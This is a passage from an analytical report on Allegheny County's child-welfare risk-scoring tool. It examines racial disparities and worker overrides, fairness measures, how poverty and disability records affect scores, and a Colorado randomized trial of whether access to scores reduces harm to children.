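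| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main result held, but two others did not. An apparent rise of about 10 points in investigations after the tool arrived disappeared. The original paper had also found the score alone more accurate than the workers (51.0 against 46.5 percent of decisions correct), but in the new data it was less accurate (48.4 against 50.4 percent). The researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. Their measure was a poor test because of the selective labels problem. It counted an investigation, even a simulated one that never took place, as correct only if the child later entered placement or was reported again within two months.

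The correction also weakened the reason for choosing 15 as the cut-off. In the new data, the simulated policy investigates 58 percent of children, well above the workers' rate, and investigating more families may by itself widen the gap. But the gap is also larger than the workers' 7.1 points at other cut-offs. It would have been 11.7 points if the county had investigated only the referrals that triggered the high-risk default, and 13.9 if it had investigated everything scored 10 or higher.

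### Which overrides closed the gap?

Overrides in both directions helped narrow the disparity. In the original data, workers closed referrals that the simulated policy would have investigated for 22.3 percent of all Black children and 17.6 percent of all white children. They investigated referrals that the policy would have turned away for 13.1 percent of all Black children and 19.5 percent of all white children. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 29.5 percent, but its totals imply 19.5.) More than half of the narrowing therefore came from extra investigations of white children.

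These percentages overstate workers' leniency toward Black families because the score recommended investigation for many more Black children, which gave workers more opportunities to close those children's referrals. Dividing the number of overrides by the number of opportunities accounts for this difference.

| Override | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Score favored investigation, workers closed the referral | 31% | 35% |
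| Score favored closing, workers investigated | 45% | 40% |

When the recommendation was the same, workers were somewhat more likely to investigate Black children. The overall gap still narrowed because the score's own gap was so large that almost any frequent overrides, even random ones, would have reduced it. If workers had overridden the score at the same rates for both groups, the gap would have fallen to about 5 points instead of 9.

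Some of the difference in override rates may reflect risk, since Black children above the cut-off were more likely to have scores high enough to trigger the default (52 against 44 percent). But the rates are a reason for caution about the claim in GroupLens' blog post on the study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), that workers "were responsible" for the reduction in disparity. Workers' decisions did lower the disparity arithmetically, but that doesn't show that they were correcting biased scores.

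Cheng and colleagues interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021 to look for an explanation. Six screeners and three supervisors thought the tool scored families with a long history with public agencies too high. One screener wanted to close a referral that scored 20. The family had used public behavioral health services more than 50 times, but the child was already in juvenile custody, so the screener saw no point in an investigation. Black families tend to have more agency records, so a worker who discounts those records could narrow the gap without thinking about race.

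Four screeners and three supervisors said they did not base decisions on race, but five screeners said they considered it in order to allow for biased reporting. One said that "colorblind assessment also feels like it's ignoring the point." Another described a white 15-year-old who needed nine root canals, and thought the dentist had not called the hotline because the boy was white.

The interviews offer a plausible explanation but can't confirm it. They took place about three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a later version of the tool, and the researchers had shown figures on disparities to the staff. The explanation also fits poorly with the override rates. If workers had mainly been correcting inflated scores for Black families, they should have closed high-scoring referrals of Black families more often than those of white families, but they closed them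 slightly less often.

Human discretion can also widen racial disparities. Cheng and colleagues discuss a study of bail hearings in which Albright found that judges departed from an algorithm's recommendations more readily for some defendants than for others. Their decisions were more racially disparate than both the recommendations and the decisions they had made before receiving them.

### Before and after the tool

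Rittenhouse and colleagues examined 79,725 discretionary referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, classing a referral as Black if any child on it was Black. Before Allegheny County introduced the tool, it was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate Black referrals than white ones. After it introduced the tool, the gap shrank by 3.3 points (95 percent confidence interval about 1.9 to 4.8).

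Part of the original gap reflected differences between the referrals. With adjustment for the allegation, the type of caller, the number and ages of the children, and the score, Black referrals were 6.4 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation before the tool was introduced. The tool cut this difference by about half.

White referrals were the comparison group, although the tool affected them too. The study therefore measures whether the tool changed decisions more for one group than for the other, assuming the gap would otherwise have stayed about the same. The researchers found no consistent earlier trend that would explain the drop in the gap. The overall gap fell sharply in the tool's first year and then rose part of the way back, but the reduction among high-scoring referrals lasted.

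For removals from home, the researchers also used a second comparison group, the abuse referrals that the law requires Allegheny to investigate whatever their score. Compared with that group, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half, among discretionary referrals. This estimate is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a reduction of 3.5 points to an increase of 0.1. The test also covers fewer years because the county had deleted older abuse records.

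The largest change was among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, where the adjusted gap fell from 9.2 points to 3.2. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the high-risk default. If they are right, the county narrowed the gap by making one kind of override harder. But a fault hid the default's flag on many early referrals, and whether the flag appeared made little difference, so the score itself may explain much of the narrowing.

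The remaining 3.2-point gap also means that staff were still slightly more likely to override a high score and close the referral if the family was white. The override rates in the other study show the same tendency.

The tool also seems to have reduced racial disparities in a few screeners' decisions. Among 29 screeners who worked in both periods, several had investigated Black families far more often than white ones, and such large gaps became rarer afterward. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool and have an interest in a data consulting company, so an independent replication would be valuable.

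### How both results can hold

Cheng and colleagues examined what would happen if the county kept the tool but removed workers' judgment, while Rittenhouse and colleagues examined what happened when the county gave workers the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the first comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They are right about the county's policy, but the comparison is still useful because it isolates the effect of overrides, which comparing outcomes before and after the county adopted the tool can't do.

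Algorithmic advice with a large racial gap can still make workers' decisions more equal, because the gap in those decisions has two sources. Black families have higher scores on average, and workers without a score treat Black and white families with similar records differently. Relying on the score alone removes this difference in treatment but gives the difference in average scores its full effect.

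Suppose that 60 percent of Black referrals and 40 percent of white referrals have high scores. Investigating only high-scoring referrals would produce a gap of 20 percentage points. Without the tool, workers investigate 65 percent of high-scoring Black referrals and 55 percent of high-scoring white ones, along with 50 percent of low-scoring Black referrals and 40 percent of low-scoring white ones. Overall, they investigate 59 percent of Black referrals and 46 percent of white ones, a gap of 13 points. With the tool, they investigate 70 percent of high-scoring referrals and 40 percent of low-scoring ones, regardless of race. The overall rates become 58 and 52 percent, a gap of 6 points. In this example, workers follow the score more closely, which by itself would widen the gap, but they also treat families with the same score alike, which narrows it by more.

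The size of the real effect is less certain than its direction. The corrected data from Stapleton and colleagues show a fall of only 0.7 points after the tool arrived, compared with 3.3 in the longer study. Stapleton and colleagues count children from 2015, while the longer study counts referrals from 2010. Pennsylvania also broadened its legal definition of abuse at the end of 2014, which could have changed the mix of calls. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found that access to a score reduced the racial gap in investigations among low-scoring children, though few children in the county they studied were Black.

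The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR, 2019), an advocacy group, objected to celebrating this kind of reduction. An early evaluation had found that Allegheny narrowed the gap in opened cases partly by opening more cases on white families. In the group's view, the county had made a harm more equal by subjecting more white families to it. Rittenhouse and colleagues' results fit the factual part of this objection, since the tool seems to have led to investigations of more high-risk white families. Whether that was harmful depends on how many of those families' children were in danger, which the gap in investigation rates doesn't measure.

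### Equal rates, equal treatment and equal errors

People who call a screening system fair may mean any of three things. Let *D* = 1 if a child is investigated, *R* be the child's race, and *Y* = 1 if the child is in serious danger that an investigation could address.

- **Equal rates** means that the agency investigates the same share of referred children in each group, so P(*D* = 1 | *R*) does not vary with race.
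- **Equal treatment at equal risk** means that children with the same chance of danger, *r*, are equally likely to get an investigation, so P(*D* = 1 | *r*, *R*) does not vary with race.
- **Equal errors** means that the agency misses the same share of endangered children in each group, P(*D* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *R*), and investigates the same share of the others, P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *R*).

Overrides can improve the first measure and worsen the third. Suppose a county receives referrals about 1,000 Black children and 1,000 white children, of whom 400 and 200 are in serious danger. These numbers are invented, and the difference in danger is a disputed assumption. If the county followed the score alone, it would investigate 80 percent of the endangered children in each group and 25 percent of the others. Workers then override the score to close the referrals of 60 Black children, 40 of whom are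 in danger, and to investigate 30 more white children, 10 of whom are in danger.

| | Black, score alone | White, score alone | Black, after overrides | White, after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children investigated | 47% | 36% | 41% | 39% |
| Endangered children missed | 20% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Other children investigated | 25% | 25% | 22% | 28% |

The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children falls from 11 percentage points to 2. But the county now misses endangered Black children twice as often as endangered white children, and it investigates a larger share of the white children who are not in danger.

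Suppose the workers choose perfectly. None of the 60 Black children whose referrals they close is in danger, and all of the 30 white children they add are. The investigation rates are again 41 and 39 percent, but no additional child is missed and no additional family gets a needless visit. The error rates are still unequal, because the county now misses 20 percent of endangered Black children and 5 percent of endangered white children. So a narrower gap in investigations could come from excellent or dangerous overrides, and unequal error rates don't necessarily mean that anyone is worse off than before.

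The real error rates in Allegheny are hard to know because the county sees only some outcomes. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a referral as a missed case if staff closed it and a child entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of white referrals and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of Black ones. Investigations that substantiated no allegation fell from 21.7 to 17.8 percent of white referrals and from 24.8 to 20.2 percent of Black ones.

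Both kinds of apparent mistake therefore became rarer in both groups, which is good evidence that the tool did not narrow the gap by neglecting Black children. It does not show that errors became more equal, because the rate of missed cases fell by 22 percent for white families and 11 percent for Black families, and the difference between them stayed at about 1.5 points. These figures are also shares of all referrals, not of endangered or safe children, so they can't establish whether the tool meets the third standard.

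### Screening or investigation?

Racial disparities can arise during screening and at other stages of a case. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200,000 maltreatment allegations in Michigan to separate the effect of screeners from that of the investigators who later visit homes. The study did not test a predictive score, but it shows how much of the racial gap in placement better screening could remove.

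The researchers wanted to compare Black and white children who faced the same risk at home. They counted a child as at risk if leaving the child at home would lead to another investigation within six months. Nobody can observe this for children in foster care, so the researchers estimated it using differences between hotline screeners. Michigan's hotline sends each call to the screener who has waited longest, so screeners receive similar mixes of families. Some screeners' calls almost never end in placement. Nearly all the children on those calls stay at home, so the share who are investigated again is roughly the share at risk among all children reported to the hotline. The researchers extrapolated to a hypothetical screener whose calls never ended in placement. They used a similar method for investigators.

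Baron and colleagues estimate that screeners sent Black children for investigation 5 percentage points more often than white children with the same risk, a relative increase of about 8 percent. Investigators then placed Black children in foster care 1.7 percentage points more often, a gap equal to half the average placement rate among investigated children. Over the whole process, Black children were 55 percent more likely to enter foster care than white children with the same risk. Screeners accounted for 13 to 19 percent of this difference and investigators for the rest.

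The split follows from a simple formula for children at a given level of risk:

placement gap = (screening gap × placement rate for investigated white children) + (investigator gap × screening rate for Black children).

Among children who would have had another investigation if they had stayed at home, the placement gap between Black and white children was 4 percentage points, nearly all of it from investigators' decisions. The screening gap was 3.8 points, and investigators placed 7.6 percent of the white children they saw, so screening contributed 0.3 points (3.8 × 0.076). The gap in investigators' placement rates was 5.8 points, and about 63 percent of the Black children in this group reached an investigator, so investigators contributed 3.7 points (5.8 × 0.63).

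Allegheny's tool directly affects only the screening stage, and even perfectly equal screening might leave most of the racial gap in removals in place.

In the Michigan results, the gap in placement rates between Black and white children was concentrated among those who were at risk by the study's measure. Screeners and investigators together placed 8.5 percent of at-risk Black children and 4.5 percent of at-risk white children, while the gap among other children was small. Baron and colleagues suggest that agencies may be leaving too many endangered white children at home, which complicates the common view that agencies remove too many Black children. White investigators placed at-risk Black children more often than at-risk white children, and Black investigators did the reverse, as if each group gave families of its own race the benefit of the doubt.

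This interpretation depends on two assumptions. One is that placement helps children at high risk, which earlier research in Michigan supports but may not hold elsewhere. The other is that a later investigation is a reasonable sign of danger. If people report Black families too readily, some Black children who are not at risk will be counted as at risk. Baron and colleagues acknowledge this and think it would make them underestimate the overall disparity. Baron, Doyle and colleagues extended the analysis to national data in *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (2024) and again found higher placement rates for Black children at equal risk.

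### Does a longer record mean more surveillance or more need?

Whether workers *should* override high scores more often for Black families depends partly on why those scores are high. *An exploratory study of addressing bias for child abuse teams* describes two competing explanations. One is that Black children more often face hardships, such as poverty, that raise the risk of maltreatment. The other is that racism leads people and institutions to watch Black families more closely and report them more often.

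The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts is a leading advocate of the second explanation. In a passage that Cheng and colleagues quote, she attributes the disproportionate number of Black children under state supervision to discriminatory decisions within the system and to racist institutions outside it. A predictive score could perpetuate this discrimination. A family that is watched more closely is reported more often, the reports raise its score, and the higher score makes another investigation more likely.

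Medical research gives this argument some support. *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine* (Shapiro, Preer and Kistin, 2024) cites evidence that emergency departments are more likely to test minority children for abuse and refer them to child protection, although race does not independently change a child's risk. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite older studies in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black and to overlook it if the child was white.

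The social work researcher Brett Drake and coauthors give more weight to need. As Rittenhouse and colleagues summarize their work, racial differences in substantiated maltreatment are similar to those in infant deaths, low birth weight and premature birth. Bias among hotline callers can't cause premature births, so the similarity suggests that the same hardships underlie both disparities. Poverty is strongly associated with maltreatment, and recent studies of income support suggest that it is partly a cause. Among families with similar incomes, the racial gaps in reports and placements are smaller, and in some studies they reverse.

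A critic can reply that birth outcomes measure hardship, not how parents treat their children. Adjusting for income may also hide discrimination, because discrimination can make a family poorer. Greater need would not refute Roberts, whose account includes institutions outside child protection. The strongest answer from Drake's side is that a hungry child needs help whatever caused the hunger, so lowering the family's score could leave the child without help. That answer assumes that an investigation brings help, but many investigations end without services.

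The Michigan data suggest that both explanations may be partly right. Among children already reported to the hotline, Baron and colleagues estimate that 12.9 percent of Black children and 14.1 percent of white children would be investigated again within six months if they stayed at home. If callers report Black families over less serious concerns, the average risk among referred Black children should be lower. But these figures cover only reported children, so they don't contradict Drake's claim that Black children as a whole have greater need.

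A screener can't settle this dispute during a phone call, but can check who made a family's earlier reports and why. Overriding a score on that basis is better than lowering the score of every Black family.

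## Do scores penalize poverty and disability, and do screeners correct for it?

Allegheny County's data warehouse mostly records help that families get from public agencies. If a parent sees a therapist through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, the county likely has a record of it. The ACLU points out in its audit that the county probably has no record if a private insurer pays. A model that uses these records can therefore give two similar families different scores because of who paid for their care.

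### The same conduct, with and without a public record

Suppose a teacher reports two families whose eight-year-olds have come to school hungry and in dirty clothes for a week. Each child lives only with a father, who has depression, and nobody has reported either family before. The scores below are invented, but the preset decisions follow Allegheny's current rules.

| | Father with private insurance | Father on Medicaid |
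|---|---|---|
| Allegation | Hungry child in dirty clothes | Hungry child in dirty clothes |
| Treatment for depression | Private therapist | Public clinic |
| Treatment appears in county records | No | Yes |
| Score | 11 | 13 |
| Preset decision | Close | None |

A two-point difference is realistic. In the county's data, the ACLU found several matched cases that differed in only one variable: whether the alleged perpetrator had ever used public behavioral health services (mental health or addiction treatment). The cases with such a history scored zero to three points higher. The difference varied because each score covers a range of probabilities, so the same variable can raise one child's score by three points and leave another's unchanged. A few matched cases can't establish the average effect, but three points would be enough to turn a 15 into an 18 and make an investigation the default.

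The model cannot distinguish private treatment from good health. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, one variable in the tool's second version equals 1 if a person has "no behavioral health history." The father with the private therapist would also get a 1.

The score for the father on Medicaid may still be right. Suppose that a parent's depression raises the chance of placement from 8 to 14 percent, whoever pays for treatment, and that one in ten families without a treatment record has a parent in private treatment. The model will estimate the chance at 14 percent for families with a record and 8.6 percent for the rest (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 14). That is correct for the father on Medicaid and too low for the father in private treatment. A screener who lowered the Medicaid father's score to match would treat the two families alike but underestimate the risk to both children.

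The score for the father on Medicaid could also be too high. Staff at public clinics may report families more readily, and some of those reports may lead to removals that would not otherwise have happened. Families with a treatment record would again have a 14 percent placement rate, even if their children were in no more danger than other children. Placement data alone can't show which explanation is right.

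### What each version counted

The county has changed these variables several times. The table combines the developers' documentation, the ACLU's audit and what the county told the Associated Press for *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*.

| Version | Poverty | Disability and behavioral health |
|---|---|---|
| First (2016 to 2018) | Cash aid, food assistance and other benefits | Specific diagnoses; Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal disability benefit |
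| Second (from November 2018) | Benefit records dropped; Medicaid payment for the child's birth, mother's education and a poverty rate included | Diagnoses dropped; any history of public behavioral health care included |
| 2.1 (in use in July 2021) | Benefit records still excluded | Any such history for the alleged victim or perpetrator; days since a parent last used services |
| Third (in use in 2023) | Benefit and birth records removed, according to the county | Specific diagnoses restored |

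Every version has also used jail and juvenile probation records. These are related to conduct but measure it poorly, because a parent who spent time in the county jail has a jail record whatever the charge and whether or not a court convicted them.

The county dropped the benefit records and diagnoses from the second version for technical reasons, not as a concession to critics, and Vaithianathan and colleagues were already working to bring behavioral health details back in a new form. Poverty could still affect a family's score through the birth records, which showed whether Medicaid had paid for a delivery years earlier.

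Small technical choices can also determine which facts affect a family's score. The first version's developers described their cut-off for selecting variables as "rather arbitrary." The ACLU notes that the cut-off could have determined whether a family's diagnoses or benefit history affected its chance of an investigation. The developers told reporters that the remark referred to their exploration of more than 800 variables, which took place more than five years earlier.

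### Is the tool aimed at poor families?

The best-known argument that scores penalize poverty comes from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) summarizes the book as arguing that such tools oversample the poor and are fundamentally flawed. Poor families have to ask the government for help that richer families buy, so a model built on government records can treat poverty as a sign of bad parenting.

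The county objected that the book unfairly described the tool as targeting poor families. Eubanks (2018) replied in print that the agency itself admits the tool oversamples households that rely on public assistance. The two sides were partly describing different things. The tool scores a family only after someone has called the hotline, so it doesn't search the county for poor parents. But once a call comes in, the county has far more data about a family that has used public services, and Eubanks is right that this can affect the result.

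Benefit records may distinguish referred families less than the dispute suggests. In the ACLU's data, which covered referrals from 2010 to 2014, 97 percent of Black households and 80 percent of other households had been eligible for at least one public benefit at some point. A record this common can't raise many families above the others. It would mainly lower the scores of families without one, who are probably better off. But the first version counted programs separately, so a family enrolled in several could still stand out.

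County officials have also defended the tool at community meetings by saying that it uses only data the county already collects and owns, according to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a critical study of the tool's governance. This answers a concern about privacy, but not Eubanks's complaint about what the existing data leave out.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) contains a stronger argument. Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, the ethicists the county had commissioned, concluded that *not* using the tool would raise significant ethical issues because it was more accurate than current decisions. If a more accurate score finds children whom screeners would have missed, poor children benefit too, since most referred children seem to come from poor families. This argument supports using a model, but it doesn't justify every variable in it.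 If a model without disability records is about as accurate, the argument supports that model equally well.

### Does a disability record predict harm or removal?

Associated Press investigations in 2022 and 2023 found that the tool had at times used SSI records and diagnoses including schizophrenia and mood disorders. The county replied that these data were "predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities might need additional support. It also said it counted SSI partly because children with disabilities are more likely to suffer abuse or neglect.

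Traci LaLiberte, who studies child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, told the Associated Press that disabled people are overrepresented in the system but that there is no evidence they harm their children at higher rates. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, said in the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, computerized or manual, that ignores parents' mental health and substance use.

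"Disability" covers conditions as different as hearing loss and psychosis. A parent in the middle of a psychotic episode may be unable to keep a baby safe, even if disabled parents as a group are no more dangerous than others. Version 2.1 used a record of any past behavioral health service, which doesn't distinguish that parent from one who saw a counselor after a divorce.

The county's reply also depends on which outcome the data predict. The model predicts placement, so if agencies and judges remove children from disabled parents more readily for the same conduct, disability will predict placement even when it doesn't predict harm. There is some evidence that agencies do this, though not from Allegheny. In 2024 the Justice Department found that Arizona's child welfare agency discriminated against disabled parents and children, and said the concerns about one mother rested on stereotypes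 and speculation.

The developers compared the whole score with hospital records, so their test doesn't show whether the disability variable helps predict danger. A score can track injuries well because it includes past referrals, even if its disability variable adds no information about danger. The county could compare rates of abusive injury among children with the same score, according to whether their parents have behavioral health records. If the variable raises scores too much, the children whose parents have these records should suffer fewer such injuries than the others.

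### The Justice Department's inquiry

In the fall of 2022, lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division urged people with concerns about Allegheny County's tool to file formal complaints, according to the Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023). One complaint came from a lawyer for the Hackneys, a couple with disabilities whose baby the county had placed in foster care. The county said in January 2023 that it had not heard from the department. The Hackneys' lawyer told the ABA Journal that the department formally opened an investigation that February. The department declined to comment.

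The department has apparently announced no finding, settlement or closure since then. Senator Welch's office (2025) reported that the department's Civil Rights Division had dropped investigations, cases and settlement agreements after new guidance told its lawyers to prioritize President Trump's executive orders. That makes it more likely that the Allegheny inquiry has lapsed, but it isn't direct evidence about this case. NCCPR (2026), a weekly news roundup by a close critic of the county, said in April 2026 that its writer had "no idea" whether the investigation was continuing and doubted that it was.

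As far as the public record goes, then, the department has neither cleared the tool nor found that it discriminates.

### Can screeners correct for a record they don't know is in the score?

To correct the score of the father on Medicaid, a screener would need to know that his treatment raised it and by roughly how much. The screener would also have to judge whether his depression endangers the child. The phone call may help with that judgment, but the screener can't learn from it how the model works.

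A screener who opens the father's file may see that he has used a public clinic. But the screen doesn't show the values the model used, as the ACLU points out, so the screener has to guess whether the clinic visits affected the score. The guessing is avoidable, because the county offers the second version's weights on request.

A screener who discounted a poor family's score, mistakenly believing it still included benefit records, would have been correcting for data the model no longer used. The correction might still have been roughly right because the model included the poverty rate and the Medicaid-funded birth, though nobody could have known this from the screen.

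A screener is even less likely to correct the other father's score, because nothing in his file suggests a missing treatment record, and a teacher who calls about a hungry child probably doesn't know that he sees a therapist. Since his score is low, the software presets the decision to close under the low-risk protocol.

Knowing about a disability can also lead a screener to count it twice. For example, a screener might read about a father's depression in the file, become more worried, and then see a score of 13 that seems to confirm the worry, even though the score is higher partly because of the same depression. Overriding the score to investigate would then add to the penalty.

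The direct evidence that screeners correct for poverty comes from interviews, in which some Allegheny workers said they disregarded a high score if they thought it mainly reflected the family's socioeconomic status. This shows that they try to correct for poverty, but not that they choose the right families or adjust by the right amount. The statistical studies of overrides compare Black families with white ones. Because Black families in the county more often have public records, we may be able to infer something about poverty from these studies. No published study appears to have compared how often screeners override scores for parents with and without a disability record.

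The county could run such a comparison with data it already has. Let *s* be the score a screener saw and *s*₀ the score the same referral would have received without the behavioral health variables. If screeners fully corrected for those variables, then among referrals with the same *s*₀, they would investigate the same share whether or not the variables had raised the displayed score:

P(investigate | *s*, *s*₀) = P(investigate | *s*₀).

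If the investigation rate still rose with *s*, screeners would not have fully corrected the penalty. But a screener might be reacting to the parent's condition itself and not to the score. Comparing these referrals with those from before 2016, when nobody saw a score, would help separate the two explanations.

### Would deleting the variables help?

Leaving these variables out would spare screeners from guessing, and people outside the agency have asked for this change. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarized seven discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others. Participants said that models should not use demographic factors or ZIP codes. They also thought that the money spent on models would do more good if the county gave it to families.

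The best test of deleting variables is the ACLU's audit, conducted with the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The county gave the researchers de-identified records with about 800 variables, nearly the same data the developers used for the second version, along with the model's weights and three months of live scores from 2021. The researchers tested the removal of the juvenile probation variables, the behavioral health variables, and the "ever-in" variables, which mark anyone who has ever had a record in a given system. They refitted the model without each group separately and also without all three at once.

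None of these deletions lowered the AUC by as much as 0.01. Removing juvenile probation, for example, lowered it from 0.739 to 0.737, so the reduced model would rank about two more pairs of children in every 1,000 in the wrong order. The researchers argue that when models are this close, keeping the variables is a policy choice, not a technical necessity. They asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published.

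The results support that argument, with two caveats. An AUC averages over all families, so a tiny drop could hide a larger loss for a small group, such as babies whose parents have a severe untreated illness. The figures also suggest that deletion changes the scores little. Among referrals with five or more people, the full model would have recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others. Without the "ever-in" variables, the gap fell from 17.4 points to 15.6. Deleting juvenile probation had a larger effect on families with probation records, reducing the share labeled high-risk by over 10 percent. The audit gives no similar figure for families with behavioral health records.

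Deleting a variable loses little accuracy but also removes little of the penalty, because other variables carry much of the same information. Suppose a simple model adds 0.5 risk points for a treatment record and 0.4 for an earlier referral. Of the families with an earlier referral, 60 percent also have a treatment record, compared with 20 percent of the rest. If the developers delete the treatment variable and refit the model, the weight on an earlier referral rises from 0.4 to 0.6 (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4), because it now also stands in for treatment. The baseline rises by 0.1 (0.5 × 0.2).

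| Family's record | Points before deletion | Points after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.1 |
| Treatment only | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Earlier referral only | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Deletion helps the family with only a treatment record a great deal and the family with both records much less. The family with only an earlier referral now has a higher score, although nothing about it has changed. Deletion therefore moves part of the penalty to families who resemble those with a treatment record.

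Developers can avoid this transfer by including the treatment variable when they fit the model, then giving every family the same value for it when they compute scores. The weight on an earlier referral would stay at 0.4, and treatment would make no difference to anyone's score. But if treatment does predict danger, the model will underestimate the risk to some children. The county would also still have to use people's health records to fit the model, even though those records wouldn't affect the scores.

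Adding private health records would put the two fathers on an equal footing without deleting any data. But it would do that by extending to everyone the surveillance that poor families already complain about, and insurers and private clinics would have good reason to refuse to share the records.

Models for other places have excluded more data. The Associated Press reported that the same developers left criminal history, ZIP codes and other geographic data out of the Los Angeles County model to address concerns about racial bias, while continuing to use such data in Allegheny. The Los Angeles model still counts whether a child in the family has ever received special education services. The trial model for California, which outperformed the SDM checklist, excluded the most: it was designed to use only child protection records, with no benefit, jail or health data. Such a model would not count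 either father's depression, but it would still give the father on Medicaid a higher score if someone at his clinic had once called the hotline.

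## Are children safer when workers see a score?

A risk score can protect a child only if it changes what somebody does and the change helps. Vaithianathan and colleagues' hospital study is evidence that Allegheny's score tracks harm, but high-scoring children could have more abusive injuries even if every screener ignored it. To learn whether using a score prevents harm, researchers have to compare children whose workers could see it with similar children whose workers could not.

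### A randomized trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills made that comparison between November 2020 and March 2022. The first time a family was due for a team's review, software randomly assigned it to one of two groups. Teams could see scores for only one of the groups, and families were supposed to stay in their group if somebody reported them again. The main analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Teams recorded a score for at least 73 percent of the children who had one available. Because some teams may not have used the scores, the trial measures the effect of having access to them. The researchers did not build the tool, though its lead developer supported the trial.

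The researchers counted each child's visits to hospitals anywhere in Colorado, starting 30 days after the referral to exclude most checkups prompted by an investigation. They included six kinds of visit that earlier research had linked to maltreatment, and one visit could fall into several categories. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

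| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children without a score | Change with a score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

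All six rates fell, but none of the changes is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The researchers combined the six types of harm into an index that weights them equally. Access to a score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (90 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.09). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial averaged 0.46 standard deviations more harm than those who did not.

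The clearest effect was among the children who suffered the most harm. When workers had no score, 1.5 percent of children were in the most-harmed 1 percent of the whole sample, and access to a score cut that share by 60 percent. Most children with a confirmed maltreatment code were in the most-harmed 1 percent.

Because it used random assignment, this trial is the best evidence that a screening score can make children safer, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Injury visits fell by 3.4 per 100 children, with a 90 percent interval from 0.3 to 6.5. A 95 percent interval would include a slight increase. In their January 2025 draft, Grimon and Mills had put the fall in injuries at 29 percent. They had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the index or the result for the worst 1 percent. Software errors also disrupted the assignment. The researchers dropped 238 children whose original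 group had been overwritten, and another 80 moved from the group without scores to the group with them. Under the least favorable assumption about those 80, the effect on the index shrinks to 0.041 and its p-value rises to 0.10.

A reduction of 21 percent also seems large for a change to which families get a visit. *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury* (Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert, 2012) examined 260,294 admissions of young children to English hospitals for fractures or head or neck injuries and found a maltreatment-related code in 3.2 percent of them. If the share were that low in Colorado, preventing every abusive injury would reduce the total by only 3.2 percent. The share is presumably higher among children already reported to a hotline. Doctors also fail to record some abuse, and poor supervision can lead to accidents. Even so, the true effect is probably smaller than 21 percent.

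The total number of hospital visits barely changed, so families did not seem to be avoiding hospitals. The trial also found no clear effect on new referrals or placements, though it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in placements.

### How harm could fall when decisions did not follow the score

Teams investigated about 30 percent of the children in each group. Without scores, they investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at nearly the same rate, and access to the scores hardly changed that. A manager who judged the tool by whether workers followed it would have concluded that it had no effect.

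Teams could not always follow the score, because state law requires some investigations and rules out others regardless of the family's history. Another visit may also add little when the agency already knows the family well. Among children with the highest score, 30 percent had been through an investigation in the previous year.

Grimon and Mills argue that the scores helped teams choose better *among* children with similar scores. Because of random assignment, children in the two groups should have faced the same average danger at the start. If children in one group came to less harm after teams closed their referrals, those teams had probably closed safer cases. With scores available, the harm index for these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower (90 percent interval roughly 0.01 to 0.11). In the group with scores, investigators, who did not normally see them, also found injuries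 on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent in the other group.

This explanation works only if investigations prevent a good deal of harm. Teams closed the referrals of 70 percent of the children. If those children were safer by 0.06 standard deviations, the 30 percent whom teams investigated must have been in more danger by 0.14 (0.06 × 70/30). For the whole group's index to fall by 0.05, the investigated children must have ended up with slightly less harm than their counterparts in the other group. Investigating them would therefore need to have prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm. This is possible if visits help most where the danger is greatest, but the underlying estimates are imprecise.

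The teams' notes offer some evidence of how discussions changed. When a score was available, the share of notes that mentioned siblings, other children or custody rose from 59 to 63 percent, and the share with words about timing, such as "new," "prior" or "immediate," rose from 65 to 69 percent. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from having to piece together a long history, so they could consider how the new allegation fitted into it. For example, a team might spend less time counting old referrals and more time asking whether a parent's new partner had moved in.

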